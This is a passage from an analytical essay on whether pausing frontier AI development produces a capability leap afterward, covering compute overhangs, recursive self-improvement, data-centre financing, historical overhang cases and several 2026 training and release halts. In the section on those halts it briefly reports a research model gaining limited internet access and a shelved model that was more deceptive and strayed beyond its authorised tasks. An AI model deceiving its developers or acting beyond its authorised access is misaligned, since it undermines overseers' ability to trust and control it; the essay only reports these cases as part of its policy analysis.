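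The paper's two most important assumptions are that compute is the only important input to research and that AI models do not speed up research through their own labour. Including human researchers as an input changes the result little. With estimates for OpenAI, halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Including AI researchers would change the result more, because their number and quality could grow much faster than those of human researchers.

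Whitfill and colleagues write about slower investment, but their equation can also be applied to catching up after a pause. It implies that the level of A depends on the total research effort so far, weighted by λ. If compute grows fourfold a year, each year's research is much larger than all the research before it. If λ = 1, so that doubling the experiments doubles the research effort, the research missed during a one-year halt would be 75% of what the company would otherwise have done by the end of the halt. A year later, that share would be only 19%. Over that year, the delay would fall from 5.3 months to less than one month, and effective compute would grow about thirtyfold instead of twelvefold.

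That is a stronger version of the leap than the four cases produced. AI Impacts left open whether a paused company catches up or merely resumes at its old rate. This result suggests that it mostly catches up if compute drives research and the chips are already there. The result is sensitive to how much work can run in parallel. If a fourfold increase in experiments only doubles the research effort (λ = 0.5), the delay a year after the pause is still about two months. The equation also leaves out the months that training takes.

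### When AI models do the research

Recursive self-improvement also adds a feedback loop. Epoch AI summarises the standard way to judge whether this loop keeps accelerating progress. Suppose doubling cumulative research effort multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^r. If r is greater than 1, each round of improvement makes the next one faster, even on the same chips. If r is less than 1, the loop still helps, but its effect gradually weakens.

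Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Many assume that software improves only threefold a year, and r would be several times higher if it improved tenfold. But if much of the measured progress came from larger training runs, AI researchers without more chips would achieve less than those estimates imply. The Epoch AI essay leans towards the view that compute will impose strong limits. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks that accounting for larger training runs changes the estimates only slightly. He expects that companies measure progress in methods every few months, which is too short a time for the growth of training runs to explain much of it. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the matter.

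A release pause does not interrupt the loop. If the loop is already speeding up, the hidden progress could be much larger than 7 points in six months. Any extra chips or staff that research gained from the pause would also have a larger effect, because early gains would help produce later ones.

A halt in research does interrupt recursive self-improvement, and the value of r then determines how well a company can catch up to where it would have been without the halt. When r is below 1, new ideas become harder to find faster than better models can help to find them. A company that has fallen behind has easier ideas left to discover, so the gap tends to close. When r is above 1, the strongest form of recursive self-improvement, the company resumes with weaker AI researchers than it would otherwise have had by then. The gap then tends to widen, even though the company would be improving faster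 than before the pause.

Timing matters too. Suppose that self-improvement takes off once a company has put a fixed amount of further computing into research, and that chips grow fourfold a year throughout. If takeoff would have come T years from now, a one-year halt starting today moves it to T′ years from now, where

4^T′ = 4^T + 3.

The halt delays takeoff by about eight months if takeoff was six months away, about five months if it was a year away, and only about six weeks if it was two years away. An early halt gives up research that would have been done on a small fleet of chips, and that research can later be done quickly on a much larger fleet. A late halt causes a longer delay, but it also leaves more chips ready when AI models can make the fastest use of them. In Forethought's formula, the ceiling on progress rises in proportion to compute, so a fleet four times as large would raise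 the ceiling from 32 to 128.

Restrictions on internal use affect the loop more directly than a release pause. Dario Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it for AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in a takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted, delayed it by 37 days. Both delays are longer than a single wait, as one would expect from a rule that applies to each new model. They are still modest because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

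Such results depend heavily on what the takeoff model assumes about research. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) separates the ability to improve measured results from the harder-to-train ability to judge whether those results have real value. The model predicts that AI will outperform top human experts in June 2027 if both abilities improve quickly, but in February 2029 if judgement improves slowly. This 20-month difference is greater than the effect of any pause calculated above.

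If judgement is the bottleneck, even a release pause might slow development. ronbodkin cites an argument by the writer Tom Reed that, outside programming, most of the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy. Existing models would still produce some of that data during a release pause, but companies would not learn how their newest models performed in hospitals, law firms or factories, and more chips could not replace that information.

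## Would companies keep investing in compute during a pause?

The leap after a pause can be large only if new chips keep arriving during the pause. Cloud companies that rent capacity to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic provide much of the money for these chips. Bank of America's analysts expect the five largest builders of data centres (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) to invest about $795 billion in 2026 and nearly $1.08 trillion in 2027, according to Reuters' *Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026). Cowen's premise is therefore largely a prediction that cloud companies would keep building, and their financiers would keep funding them, even if some of their biggest customers had nothing new to sell.

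### Why spending would continue at first

Epoch AI estimates that an order for tens of thousands of chips takes roughly half a year to fill, compared with about two years for a gigawatt-scale data centre. A data centre of that size ordered on the first day of a one-year pause would open about a year after releases resume. If everyone knows when the pause will end, it gives the builder little reason to cancel, and a company that did cancel would be short of capacity just when its rivals were launching new models.

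Developers have also committed to compute spending years ahead. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, come to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Kahn explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that Anthropic must pay much of its cloud bill whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its customers can leave at short notice.

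Suppose a pause kept Anthropic's revenue flat. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has about $131 billion in hand. Its costs other than compute were roughly $5 billion that quarter. At those rates, it would fall short by about $24 billion in the first year. The gap would then widen to about $70 billion a year, because Anthropic projects in its filing $451.6 billion of obligations by the end of 2030. The cash would last about two and a half years. Anthropic could therefore meet its obligations through a one-year pause, but it would need to grow to pay for its contracts in the long run.

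Some contracts are easier to leave. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity under agreements that run to May 2029, but either side can end them on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would still have the chips and could rent them to someone else, so the total amount of compute would not fall at first.

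Owners also have good reason to keep finished data centres running. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion and its operating costs at $0.9 billion a year. Once the $38 billion has been spent, the owner is better off renting out the data centre than closing it as long as the rent exceeds the operating costs. Existing capacity is therefore likely to stay in use, but an owner who has not started building can still save nearly all of the $38 billion by cancelling.

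### What new releases pay for

In June 2026, when the US government was restricting access to the newest models, Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who had worked in the White House, gave reasons to expect spending to fall. In a post that Willison (2026) also quotes, he argued that developers earn back a significant part of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, so each week of delay cuts into that period. He added that companies are building data centres for a worldwide market, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve only the customers a government approved.

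OpenAI's finances support Ball's claim that the period is short. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate that OpenAI took in about $6 billion during GPT-5's four months as its flagship and spent $4 billion on the compute to serve customers, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion. Research and development in the four months before the launch had cost about $5 billion, so GPT-5 probably did not recover its costs even without a delay.

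But Ball's argument applies less well to a pause that covers every company, because such a pause delays income from the next model but also gives the current one longer to make a profit. GPT-5 lost its lead partly because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. If no company had been able to release a better model, GPT-5 would have kept its lead, and at half a billion dollars of gross profit a month it would have earned back the $5 billion in ten months.

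But research costs would continue during a pause. OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025, or $1.25 billion a month, two and a half times what GPT-5 was bringing in after serving costs. Investors covered the rest because they expected later models to earn far more. Anthropic was in a better position in the first half of 2026. By Kahn's figures, it had $16.3 billion in revenue, paid $2.4 billion to serve its models and spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. Revenue from existing models could have covered that research compute with about $4 billion left over, before salaries and other costs.

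During a year-long pause, a company might finish two or three models and eventually sell only the last. The unsold models would not be a complete loss, because final training runs are a small part of research spending and most of the other work would carry over to later models.

Ball's point about the worldwide market seems harder to answer. The point would matter little if existing models stayed on sale everywhere and new ones were later sold on the same terms. But if investors thought the government would use the pause to start choosing customers, they would expect lower income for the whole life of a data centre. The pause could then reduce orders even if it lasted only a few weeks.

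### How lenders and shareholders might react

Cloud companies used to pay for their data centres out of profits. By mid-2026, Epoch AI expected capital spending by the five largest builders to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Veiga (2026) reports in *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* that Alphabet was raising $80 billion by selling shares and that Amazon had sold $54 billion of bonds in March. The more these companies rely on outside funding, the more their investment during a pause would depend on how investors viewed the pause.

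So far lenders have been generous. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits from sales of these chips, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the debt with this protection carries 5.75% interest, and the $4.5 billion without it carries 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

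That conclusion assumes that developers' revenue keeps growing. Epoch AI notes that lenders have little evidence of how Anthropic would fare through a change in regulation, and a pause would be such a change. The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as chips arrive, with around $24 billion due by summer 2027. Deals already signed might well survive a pause, since the chips serve as security and Broadcom can take over the lease, but the next deals would cost more. *Data Center Stocks Fall as Investors Reassess AI Expansion Timeline* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a bond from CoreWeave, a heavily indebted company that rents out AI chips, yielded around 15% in October. Interest on $38 billion is $5.7 billion a year at 15%, compared with $2.2 billion at 5.75%.

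Investors had a chance to react to a possible slowdown in September 2026 when, over one weekend, Dario Amodei called for slower model development and Sam Altman and others backed him. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that on Monday morning Nvidia fell more than 3% and an index of chip makers fell almost 6%, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose by between 1% and 2%. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, thought the difference made sense. He said that if progress slowed, the cloud companies would all stop building and "just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep rising while their spending fell, as Amazon's did when it stopped adding warehouses after the pandemic.

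This is the best market evidence against Cowen's premise, but it is weak. Oil prices and interest rates were also rising that day, and Luria himself doubted that anyone was really slowing down. The calls were also for slower development, whereas a pause in releases would leave more of the demand for chips in place. Other investors drew the opposite conclusion. Erik Kratz of Arena Private Wealth told Reuters that chief executives' calls for guardrails would not stop building, and that a credible safety framework would make long-term spending easier to finance. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) quotes a Wall Street veteran who thought that constraints would make the boom last longer.

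### A model of the financial cost

One private investor, concerned about the effect on their own holdings, has modelled a much harsher pause. In this scenario, an international agency severely limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90%, and AI capabilities advance at a fifth of their usual speed. The investor's central estimate is that the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, would fall 27.8% immediately and still be down 17.6% after a year.

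| Group of companies | Immediate change in share value | Change after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | −69% | −64% |
| Chip makers | −56% | −50% |
| Large cloud companies | −34% | −24% |
| Makers of AI applications | −44% | −34% |
| Other companies in the index | −12% | −1% |

The investor concedes that the numbers depend on fairly arbitrary assumptions. The immediate fall ranges from 19% to 36%, depending on the assumptions about how important AI is to the economy and how much of its value needs new training runs. The length of the pause hardly matters, with a fall of 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year pause.

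What happens after the pause explains that last result. The central case assumes that regulation then holds AI progress to half its unrestricted rate. AI companies lose about $1.8 trillion of revenue during the two-year pause, but by 2040 they are losing $175 trillion a year. Even the mildest version holds progress to 75% of the unrestricted rate, so the model has no case in which development returns to full speed. It mostly estimates the cost of a lasting change in the system, which is the exception Cowen allows for.

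The model also assumes that, without a pause, economic growth would rise to 30% a year by 2040. With the 4–5% that Moll and Imas consider reasonable, there would be far less AI revenue to lose. One intermediate result is an $840 trillion loss in the value of AI companies, which is more than eleven times the combined value of all the shares in the model, so the 28% cannot follow directly from it. The model takes the 90% cut in training spending as an input, so it cannot be used to predict whether companies would cut their spending at all.

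A fall of 28% would be far larger than any sell-off in 2026 over fears of limits on AI. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% after voters in the November midterm elections backed restrictions on data centres. Those votes limited construction in some places, though, and did not halt development.

### How much compute could sit unused?

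Chips bought before they are needed lose value. At the rate AI chips have recently been improving, a company that buys at the end of a one-year pause gets the same performance for about a third less than one that buys at the start. Interest adds to the cost of buying early. For a one-month pause, waiting saves only about 3%, which is hardly worth the risk of losing a place in the queue for chips.

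This loss depends on the chips sitting idle, but in 2026 demand for them was high. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that rental prices for four-year-old H100 chips had been falling but began to soar because customers wanted every chip available. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the rise in rental prices across the industry at about 30%.

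The shortage may get worse. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares supply and demand in tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. The world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators of demand were growing about tenfold. Epoch AI stresses that the comparison is uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows which models produce the tokens. Supply may also have grown faster since then. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that capacity for AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

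In a release pause, most new chips would probably go to customers of existing models. This supports Cowen's premise, because the chips would earn money. But demand grew tenfold while models were getting better, and much of it came from agents that older models could not have run. With no new releases, demand would almost certainly grow more slowly. If it grew more slowly than supply for long enough, the shortage would become a surplus, and buyers would have a reason to cut chip orders.

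A halt in training and research would free many chips at once, but other users could absorb them fairly quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If half of that went to research, as at OpenAI, a halt at all three would free 10–15% of the total. The world's stock of AI compute tripled that year, and at that rate other users would absorb the freed chips in one to two months. The leading developers have since grown faster than the industry, so the freed share would be somewhat larger now.

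Little compute would sit idle in either case, but there could still be an overhang, because companies could move chips from serving customers to frontier training when the pause ends. They would have to give up the income from those customers, which would make the move expensive during a compute shortage. If they had rented chips out, they might also have to wait for the leases to end.

A reader asked Yglesias whether an AI slowdown would burst the bubble and sink the economy. AI-related investment accounted for almost 40% of American growth in the first three quarters of 2025, according to a Federal Reserve estimate that Epoch AI cites. Yglesias argues that we can't simply subtract that investment from growth, because a market economy would find other uses for the resources now devoted to AI.

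If he is right, a pause would do less economic damage than many people fear, but less compute would also accumulate, because electricians who moved to housing would no longer be wiring data centres. Makers of memory chips could switch to other customers especially easily, because those customers are waiting. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI would take most of the world's memory production in 2026 and 69% in 2027, and the shortage has already made laptops and phones more expensive. When the pause ended, AI companies would have to outbid other buyers to get all these resources back.

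### One month, one year or no end date

Whether a company orders a new data centre during a pause depends mainly on whether it expects to be able to sell new models by the time the building opens. Suppose a $38 billion data centre will earn $50 billion over its life if new frontier models are on sale by then, and $25 billion if only existing ones are. Both figures are invented, and both are in today's money after running costs. If p is the probability that new models will be on sale, the expected earnings are

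50p + 25(1 − p),

in billions of dollars. They cover the cost only if p is at least 52%. If compute is so scarce that existing models alone would earn $35 billion, a 20% chance is enough.

| | One month | One year, with a trusted end date | No end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres nearly finished | Open as planned | Open as planned | Mostly open; owners may seek other tenants |
| New data-centre orders | Continue | Mostly continue, because the sites open after the pause | Fall unless existing models can fill them |
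| Chip orders | Hardly change | Some move towards the end of the year | Depend on demand for existing models |
| Saving from buying chips at the end | About 3% | About 33% | Impossible to plan for |
| Growth in a leading developer's chips | About 12% | Up to fourfold | Continues while earlier orders arrive, then slows |

The last row assumes OpenAI's recent fourfold yearly growth. A one-month pause would hardly affect investment, but little compute would accumulate in that time. A one-year pause that companies trusted to end on schedule fits Cowen's argument best, because it is long enough for a large build-up and short enough for companies to keep most of their orders. Without an end date, the build-up might continue for a year or two as builders finished what they had started. After that, it would depend on demand for models released before the pause.

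Investment during a pause depends more on how long people expect the pause to last than on how long it actually lasts. If a government announces a three-month pause and then extends it to two years, companies will already have ordered chips and data centres they expected to need soon, and many of those will be delivered before releases resume. If it announces an indefinite pause and lifts it after a year, companies may have cancelled projects that take two years to restart. Extensions cannot sustain investment for long, however, because after the second or third one, lenders would probably treat the pause as indefinite even if the government announced a new end date.

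## What happened after earlier interruptions, in AI and in other technologies?

Pauses followed by leaps seem to be rare in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023) opens by answering its title with "No." But that answer rests on fewer usable cases than it suggests, and the AI interruptions of 2026 were too short to settle the question.

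### The search for past overhangs

AI Impacts looked for cases in which something outside a technology, such as a war or a law, interrupted its progress while an important input kept improving, as engines might for vehicles or chips for AI. In these cases, progress after the interruption would be much faster than before until the technology returned to its old trend. The outside cause matters because technologies also stall when engineers run into technical problems, and those stalls are poor evidence about the effects of a policy.

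AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs from two collections, looking first for the right shape and then for its cause. One collection has 135 entries, mostly showing a technology's cost and the quantity produced, and the other has 21 case studies, mostly of record performance. AI Impacts also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to more urgent work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could hardly obtain these engines until after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. The record then rose extremely fast for two years, but stalled again just short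 of the pre-war trend. Few people had put serious money into such cars, and AI Impacts suspects that someone would have fitted a jet engine earlier if more had been at stake.

Optical cables fit this pattern even better, as their capacity grew, stalled and then caught up with its trend, but the stall came from the technology itself. Most new generations of cable had needed one major design change. The fourth needed three at once, so it took longer to arrive and brought a bigger improvement. Particle accelerators also advanced in waves, each of which began with a new design and slowed as engineers ran out of ways to improve it.

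Prohibition in the United States lasted from 1920 to 1933 and then ended completely. Industrial methods improved greatly in those years and other countries kept producing alcohol, so American producers might have returned with much lower costs. AI Impacts could not find comparable price data from before and after the ban, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden drop in price.

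Other restrictions never fully ended. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Scientists resumed most of this work after a conference at Asilomar in 1975, but under strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt. Nuclear power was getting cheaper in the 1960s until safety regulation reversed the trend. People who want looser rules today hope costs could fall by a factor of ten, back to their 1960s level. Catching up fully with the old trend would take a millionfold fall, which they do not expect.

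AI Impacts concludes that if an AI pause ended at all, progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than jump ahead. It still considers an overhang plausible.

This conclusion rests on few fair tests. A fair test requires an outside interruption that ends completely, an input that improves throughout, and good data from before and after the gap. AI Impacts does not count how many of its technologies meet those conditions. Of the cases it describes in detail, only the land speed record clearly meets them, and the record leapt after the interruption. One reader asked why the summary was a flat "no" when the research had found such a case. Another thought that nearly all of the examples looked like overhangs. The reply was that these examples were the best matches, and that hundreds of other graphs looked nothing like an overhang.

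Readers' most interesting counterexample was the naval treaties between the world wars. The great powers agreed in 1922 to limit battleships, and the system broke down in 1936. Naval aircraft improved throughout that period, and between 1940 and 1945 the US Navy grew from about 2 million tons to more than 11 million, with aircraft carriers at its centre. AI Impacts' researcher looked at naval tonnage for many countries and saw something like an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. The figures were unreliable, and some were apparently wrong by a factor of ten. A naval writer also pointed out that a war with Japan would have prompted a huge American building programme with or without the treaties.

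### How closely AI resembles these cases

AI Impacts offers three tentative reasons why overhangs are rare, and each applies to AI only in part. One is that temporary bans tend to become permanent. When a ban is due to expire, the coalition that won it is still there, while the industry that opposes it has less money and influence. AI Impacts cites a study of closely decided American referendums that found about 40% of the resulting policies were still in force a century later. This is a good reason to doubt that a legal pause would end on time, but a company that pauses its own work can restart whenever it likes.

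Another reason is that a ban dispels hype. Investors leave quickly, while skilled people leave more slowly but are harder to win back. This argument was stronger in 2023, when AI companies depended much more on promises. Anthropic's existing models now bring in billions of dollars each quarter, so a short release pause would probably not persuade investors or engineers that AI had no future.

The third reason is that a pause reduces demand for the input. Jet engines kept improving because air forces and airlines paid for them, and record-breaking cars made up almost none of the market. But AI is one of the main uses of advanced chips, and the only use of some. A halt in all AI work would therefore slow the improvement of chips too, while a pause only in releases would slow it much less.

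There is also a reason to expect a bigger leap in AI than in other technologies. A reader of the AI Impacts post argued that most technologies are held back by research into the technology itself, so a better input helps them little, whereas AI may be held back by compute, which keeps getting cheaper. In the two-input model used earlier, chips account for 28% to 67% of the growth in effective compute on a log scale, depending on the growth rates assumed, so compute is a big part of what limits AI but far from all of it.

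AI companies could also use a better input sooner than racing teams could. Putting a jet engine in a car meant designing a new kind of car, but a developer can train on more chips with much the same software. A jump in AI capability might therefore come within months of the restart. If AI otherwise followed the pattern of the land speed record, capability would grow faster than before the pause but remain below the level it would have reached without one.

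### The interruptions of 2026

Between June and November 2026, AI companies stopped or postponed some part of their work at least five times.

The first interruption began on June 12, when the White House imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to take down its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to *AI #173*. The legal publication Lawfare reports that they returned on July 1. For those 19 days the public had no access to the best model on the market, but Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, and Z.ai released a new model in the first week. The order did not forbid training, though it may have applied to some of Anthropic's internal research.

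On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. Smaller runs and evaluations continued.

OpenAI's next halt went further. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This is the closest thing to a real training pause that a leading developer has disclosed, and it lasted 11 days. It did not apply to sales of existing models. When training resumed, OpenAI no longer gave its frontier training runs live internet access.

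During that halt, on September 28, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI kept developing the series and released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the public waited two to six weeks longer than planned for a new model.

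The most recent case is Anthropic's. On November 30 its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed rules for Congress to adopt and described similar steps the company had already taken. Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported.

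Much of Anthropic's other work continued. Amodei said smaller-scale research would let the company make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). But the company restricted more than the one training run. It had limited internal use of one frontier model until it could test it further. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. This delayed some launches (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). More than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders of capability work, are moving to safety and security, on top of dozens who moved earlier.

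Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the delay changed. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the key passage on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader there wondered whether Anthropic had finished pre-training one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. The question is reasonable, since Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. Figures on how the company divided its chips in November and December would answer it.

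Even if the delay is entirely real, it may have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median effect of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. This may be compatible with Amodei's statement that Anthropic will make up far less than the full six weeks. The next model may well come out several weeks late, but later models may hardly be late at all, because chips and methods keep improving while the training run is on hold.

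Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. This fits Cowen's premise that investment would continue, but it is only one day of trading, less than two weeks after the company went public, and the rise may have had other causes.

### Capability before and after the halts

Epoch AI reported in its November 11 newsletter that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch AI noted that the new score was above the earlier trend of about 14 points a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matched the new record a week later.

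A simple before-and-after comparison makes it look as if the interruptions caused scores to rise faster. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, scores rose from 150 to 162.5, or about 15 points a year. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, just after the first interruption, they rose another 11.5 points in five months, or nearly 28 points a year, almost double the earlier pace.

Part of that difference may be measurement error. The 90% interval for Fable 5 extends about 3.5 points in each direction. If the score for Fable 5.2 is equally uncertain and the errors are independent, the gain between the two models was between 6.5 and 16.5 points. The old trend would have produced about 6 points in five months, so the speed-up is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

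The halts themselves were too short to leave a visible mark on the Index.

| Interruption | What stopped | Length | Usual progress in that time, at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn | Public access to two models | 19 days | 0.7 points |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | 14 days | 0.5 points |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days | 0.4 points |
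| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | One release | 2–6 weeks | 0.5–1.6 points |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pre-training of the next model | At least 6 weeks | At least 1.6 points |

OpenAI's August halt covered only part of its training. Even if the company had made no progress during its August and September halts and had then caught up completely, the catch-up would have added about one point to its later growth.

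The June withdrawal could hardly have produced Fable 5.2's nearly six extra points either. If Anthropic had moved every chip that served customers to research for all 19 days, research would have gained about 25% more compute, by Kahn's figures for the company's spending. If methods also improved 25% faster in that time, the lasting gain would be about two days of progress, or less than a tenth of a point.

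### An acceleration that had already begun

METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests a better explanation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29, interviewing about 15 employees and studying data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

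The acceleration therefore began about eight months before the first interruption of 2026. METR also finished its fieldwork before Anthropic put off its training run, so the delay can't have affected the results.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. METR tentatively guesses that AI's own help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This estimate is much less certain than the timing of the speed-up. METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems, and most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI models do best.

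When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. Anthropic's figure may be higher because its earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The public scores fit the lower figure fairly well. Over the full 15 months from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, they rose by about 19 points a year, or 1.4 times the trend of 14 points a year.

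Other signs of acceleration came before most of the halts. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reported by the end of May that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, was growing eightfold a year, up from 4.7-fold in 2025. This is indirect evidence at best, because much of the change came from fast-growing Anthropic making up a larger share of the total. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15, a month before OpenAI's first halt, had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-driven research.

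A separate METR report on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found the same acceleration. It reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The best public models now succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours.

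Showing that a halt caused any of this would require knowing how the same company would have developed without it. The closest substitute is to compare companies. Anthropic had not announced any halt in training before it released Fable 5.2, while OpenAI had halted some or all of its frontier training for 25 days. Their best models were level in November. There is therefore no sign that OpenAI's halts led to a leap or did lasting damage, but the many other differences between the companies could easily hide an effect of a few points in either direction. Google offers a third comparison, since none of the interruptions stopped its work. Constantin reported that Google DeepMind, in late November, credited self-improvement for a leap by its Gemini models.

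Later halts will also be hard to judge, because if development is speeding up anyway, progress after almost any pause will be faster than progress before it. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from speeding up further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong.

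### What would count as evidence

Each of the three readings of "accelerated" would need different evidence. The easiest to check is that the public sees a sudden jump. To confirm this, outside evaluators would test a company's internal models during a release pause, and the best public score would have to jump to the internal score when the pause ended. The best public model improved overnight when Fable 5 returned on July 1, but this jump only restored what customers had been using on June 11.

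To show that development itself speeds up after a pause, evaluators would need a company's internal scores from before, during and after a halt in training. Those scores would have to rise faster after the halt than before it, with no similar change at companies that had kept training. With an error of about five points in the difference between two scores, catch-up would be visible only if the halt had set the company back by more than five points, which would take over four months at the old rate of progress or about two months at twice that rate. None of the training halts of 2026 was that long.

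The claim that a pause leaves capability above the no-pause path is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe that path. A forecast made before the pause would be too imprecise to stand in for it. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. With a historical rate of 14 points a year, that range means a gain of 18 to 42 points in twelve months. A better test would be a long pause that covered some companies and exempted others that had been progressing at the same rate. If the paused companies ended up with more capable models, and their records showed that they had moved chips or staff into research, that would be good evidence for the claim. Anthropic's current delay is unlikely to provide such evidence, because the company is moving staff out of capability research.

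## Does a pause help if development catches up afterwards?

Even if development catches up completely after a pause, the models that would have appeared during the pause still arrive later, and people can use that time to prepare. The delay helps with protective work that only needs time, but it helps less with work that can hardly begin until the new models exist.

### Six months gained, then full catch-up

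A company that halted training and research for six months and then progressed at twice its usual rate for the next six would end the year where steady progress would have taken it. The usual rate is 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the company would gain nothing in the first half of the year and 14 points in the second.

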